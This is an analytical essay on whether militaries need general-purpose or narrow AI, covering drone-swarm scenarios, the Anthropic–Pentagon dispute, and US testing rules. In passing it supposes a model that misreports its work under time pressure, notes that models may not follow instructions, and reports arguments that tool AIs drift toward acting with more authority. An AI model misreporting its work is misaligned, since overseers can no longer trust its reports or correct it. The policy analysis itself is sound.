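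The developers' point about networks is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on sales claims. The largest models run in distant data centres, which an enemy can cut off by jamming the connection or attack directly, as Iran did when it targeted an Amazon facility in Bahrain. Sherman Williams, who invests in defence startups, told Defense One that a model "85% as capable" that still works on a damaged network is more useful than a better one nobody can reach. If usefulness were proportional to capability, the local model would be the better choice whenever the connection was available less than 85% of the time. An army could also carry the local model as a backup and use the larger one when the connection was working.

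This objection applies to remote computing, but a local model can still be general-purpose. Williams says the startups mostly adapt open-source models to run in classified settings. One of Smack's two product lines works like the well-known chatbots, but with military training data. By the policing paper's test, these are general-purpose models. Military training changes the subjects a model covers, but it doesn't restrict the model to one task.

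### The unforeseen, and the faster opponent

The case for narrow software depends on someone identifying the tasks early enough to build tools for them. A new tool can take years to reach its users, as ACAS Xa did. Most of that delay was regulatory, and a country at war would move faster. But each tool would still need its own data, tests and maintenance, so soldiers would have none for a task that first appeared a week earlier.

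Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), by James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College, makes the most extreme version of this argument. Lacey imagines a war in which thousands of swarms, each with thousands of drones, attack at once while software agents fight over computer networks and satellites. He predicts that any military that keeps humans in the loop, or even on it, "will lose" because it will be destroyed while it waits for a person. His scenario requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every cognitive task at least as well as people. He expects AGI by 2035 even on pessimistic assumptions.

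Lacey argues that military AI needs to be both fast and broad, but the evidence for each claim differs. In one example, a swarm of 10,000 drones loses 1,000 at its first target, and agents must redirect some of the remaining 9,000. That is largely an assignment problem, which narrow solvers handle well. The fastest systems already in use, such as the software that pulls an F-16 out of a dive, are also narrow. The need for speed is therefore a reason to remove people from decisions, but only the need to invent new tactics, which Lacey also describes, is a reason to use broad software.

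Two of his concessions weaken the second argument. He accepts that AGI systems "may also prove brittle" when they meet something outside their training data, although coping with the unfamiliar is the main reason to want them. He also wants officers to write down the commander's intent before the war, probably in tens of thousands of pages, because the machines would have no moral sense. Those officers would have to foresee what the machines should not do, which means listing situations in advance, the task he treats as impossible for narrow systems.

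The claim that the faster side wins also needs a condition. Speed multiplies the value of a force's average decision, so it helps only if those decisions do more good than harm. Suppose that a right decision gains 1 point and a wrong one, such as shooting down a friendly aircraft, loses 3. A careful force that is right 95% of the time gains an average of 0.8 points per decision, while a hasty one that is right 80% of the time gains 0.2. If the hasty force decides ten times as fast, it gains 2 points while the careful force gains 0.8, so it wins. But if a wrong decision loses 5 points, the hasty force loses an average of 0.2 points per decision, or 2 points while the careful force gains 0.7.

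These numbers are invented, and commanders won't know the real ones. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that militaries don't necessarily want to remove people but may feel forced to. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, has asked how the United States would respond to an enemy whose machines made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. A force could give up human control because it feared such an enemy, even if the enemy's machines were losing battles.

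### Many services or one agent

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, could together do whatever a single general agent could. Some of these services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep expanding to cover new tasks.

In a war, for example, an enemy might start using inflatable decoys that fool the existing image-recognition program. Analysts would collect pictures of the decoys, a development service would train a detector on them, testers would try it on pictures not used in training, and commanders would add it to their system. No program on the battlefield would need a wide range of abilities.

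Drexler's approach depends on having enough time to build and test a new tool. A few days may be enough for decoys, but the Patriot crew that faced the Tornado had about one minute, too little for any development service to help. The approach also requires the services to work well together, and errors can accumulate along a chain of tools even when each tool is good.

Today a general-purpose model would probably develop the narrow tools, since these models already write a great deal of software. An army could use the model for development and send only the tested, narrow tools to the field. This seems to be one of the better compromises available, because testers would examine a fixed program with a known job. They would have to write their tests without relying on the same model, or the same misunderstanding could end up in both the tool and the tests.

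The essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued against this kind of restraint in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Gwern's economic argument is that people who let software act will outcompete those who use it only for advice, because advice has to wait for a person to act on it. Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

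Gwern's economic reason implies pressure to give a system more authority, and the second reason implies pressure to give it more inputs and let it learn in use. Neither implies that the system needs to do more kinds of tasks. The software that flew the X-62A against an F-16 was an agent in Gwern's sense, yet it could do very little except fly and fight. So Gwern may be right that tools tend to turn into agents, but an army might still not need a general-purpose model.

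The drone contest and the special operations tool for threat warnings both fit the prediction about authority, since each reduces the need for human approval. But after decades of use, TCAS still only advises the pilots on most airliners. This is probably partly because regulators impose the same rules on every airline, so none gains an advantage by giving the computer more authority. Gwern's argument depends on competition that nobody can regulate, and war is much closer to that than air travel is.

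### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic came into dispute over these questions. Anthropic's Claude was then the only frontier model cleared for the most highly classified military networks. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

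Anthropic and the Pentagon seem to have agreed that Claude was unreliable. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company didn't think the military could safely rely on its models in combat. The Pentagon also had deep reservations, partly because language models hallucinate and may "not follow instructions". It deployed Claude widely anyway because it was anxious to give troops some generative AI.

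The Pentagon's dependence on one supplier alarmed its leaders. Claude reportedly played a role in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic officials later asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called this "a whoa moment for the whole leadership" because the company might cut off access during an operation.

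So the two sides disagreed mainly about who should set the limits. Starr's division of labour doesn't fully support either side. Anthropic could report how often its model fails, but public authorities would decide how much risk is acceptable. Those authorities would also have to state a limit and test against it, which nobody has done for military AI, according to Khlaaf and West.

The proposed ban on autonomous weapons would also have been narrower than it sounds. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Claude's reported work in the Maven targeting software would not have met that definition, because people approved the targets. Just Security points out that the term has no generally agreed meaning, so a contract that used it would need its own definition.

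OpenAI accepted a different kind of limit in its own agreement for classified networks. Its head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, said the contract allows access only through the cloud, while autonomous systems have to run their models "at the edge", meaning on the device itself. She concluded that nobody could build OpenAI's models directly into weapons or sensors.

This limit on where the model runs is easy to verify, but it has little effect on what the model can influence. A model in a data centre can still recommend targets to people, or send instructions to drones while the radio link works. The limit does stop a drone from carrying the model beyond its operators' reach, which would be one of the hardest situations to supervise.

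After the talks failed, the Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a security danger. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). According to these accounts, neither court based its decision on whether Claude is reliable enough for combat.

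The government has also tried to prevent any other company from gaining the same influence. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. In his June memorandum, NSPM-11, President Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

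The rule about changes helps testers, because their results remain valid only while the model stays the same. But it could also delay a necessary correction. If a supplier discovered that its model misreported its work under time pressure, the supplier couldn't fix the military copy until the government approved the change.

### What the rules require testers to do

The United States has no separate testing standard for general-purpose models in military use. Three documents set most of the policy:

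| Document | What it covers | Narrow systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Realistic tests, and new tests after changes | The same inside a weapon; no requirement for one that only advises |
| Pentagon AI strategy (January 2026) | Adoption of AI across the Pentagon | A board can waive testing rules that aren't set by law | The same waivers, and adoption within 30 days of release |
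| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | All national security AI | Testing, evaluation, validation and verification | The same, while making frontier models available "without delay" |

The directive has the most detailed requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, testers must evaluate it again. Senior officials must approve certain weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive this requirement for "urgent military need". Congress now requires the Pentagon to report such waivers.

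These rules classify a weapon by what its operator does, regardless of its software, so a narrow target tracker and a language model formally face the same tests. The tests would be much harder for the language model to pass, because testers would have to cover a far wider range of inputs and repeat the work for each new version.

Few general-purpose models undergo these tests, because the directive applies only to weapons. It clearly doesn't cover a planning assistant, and it probably doesn't cover Maven's targeting functions, since they recommend targets and another system does the firing. The directive could therefore require more evidence for a drone's steering software than for the program that recommended the drone's target.

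It is also hard to tell how much the senior review achieves. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had been autonomous enough to need a review, or officials had granted waivers.

The January strategy pushes in the opposite direction. Kane and Chaudhry report that it requires the Pentagon to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release and leaves the details to later guidance. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless a law imposes them. The department then missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption, but they warn that rushed evaluation can undermine it, because operators will avoid a tool if nobody can tell them when it fails.

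They also write that the June memorandum requires deployment within a month, but the text published by the White House contains no such deadline. It gives agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can bring in new models rapidly. Officials had the same 120 days, until early October, to submit for review the standard methods for testing national security AI. Agencies were therefore ordered to adopt frontier models without delay about four months before the testing methods were due. But the memorandum also requires agencies to choose AI that is "optimized for their intended use", which an official who prefers a narrow tool could cite.

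Trump also ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, a deadline that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts in early September. There was still no public sign of a new version in early December. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what the Pentagon would do to protect American and allied troops if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the letter as an attempt to make the Pentagon disclose how it is handling these risks. A Senate panel has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

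The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its planners received deadlines two months after Hegseth proposed the command. If the command fields weapons at a similar pace, reviews under the old directive could become far more frequent than they have been so far.

A 30-day limit constrains a general-purpose model much more than a narrow one. Suppose 20 experts judge a new model's answers for 22 working days, eight hours a day. At ten minutes per answer, they can judge about 21,000. If the model has one permitted job and makes no serious mistakes, they can use the 3/p rule to exclude failure rates above about one in 7,000. If it has 50 jobs, each job gets about 420 trials, and they can exclude only rates above about one in 140. If four of the eight suppliers each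 released a new model every three months, the next one would arrive, on average, about a week before the experts had finished.
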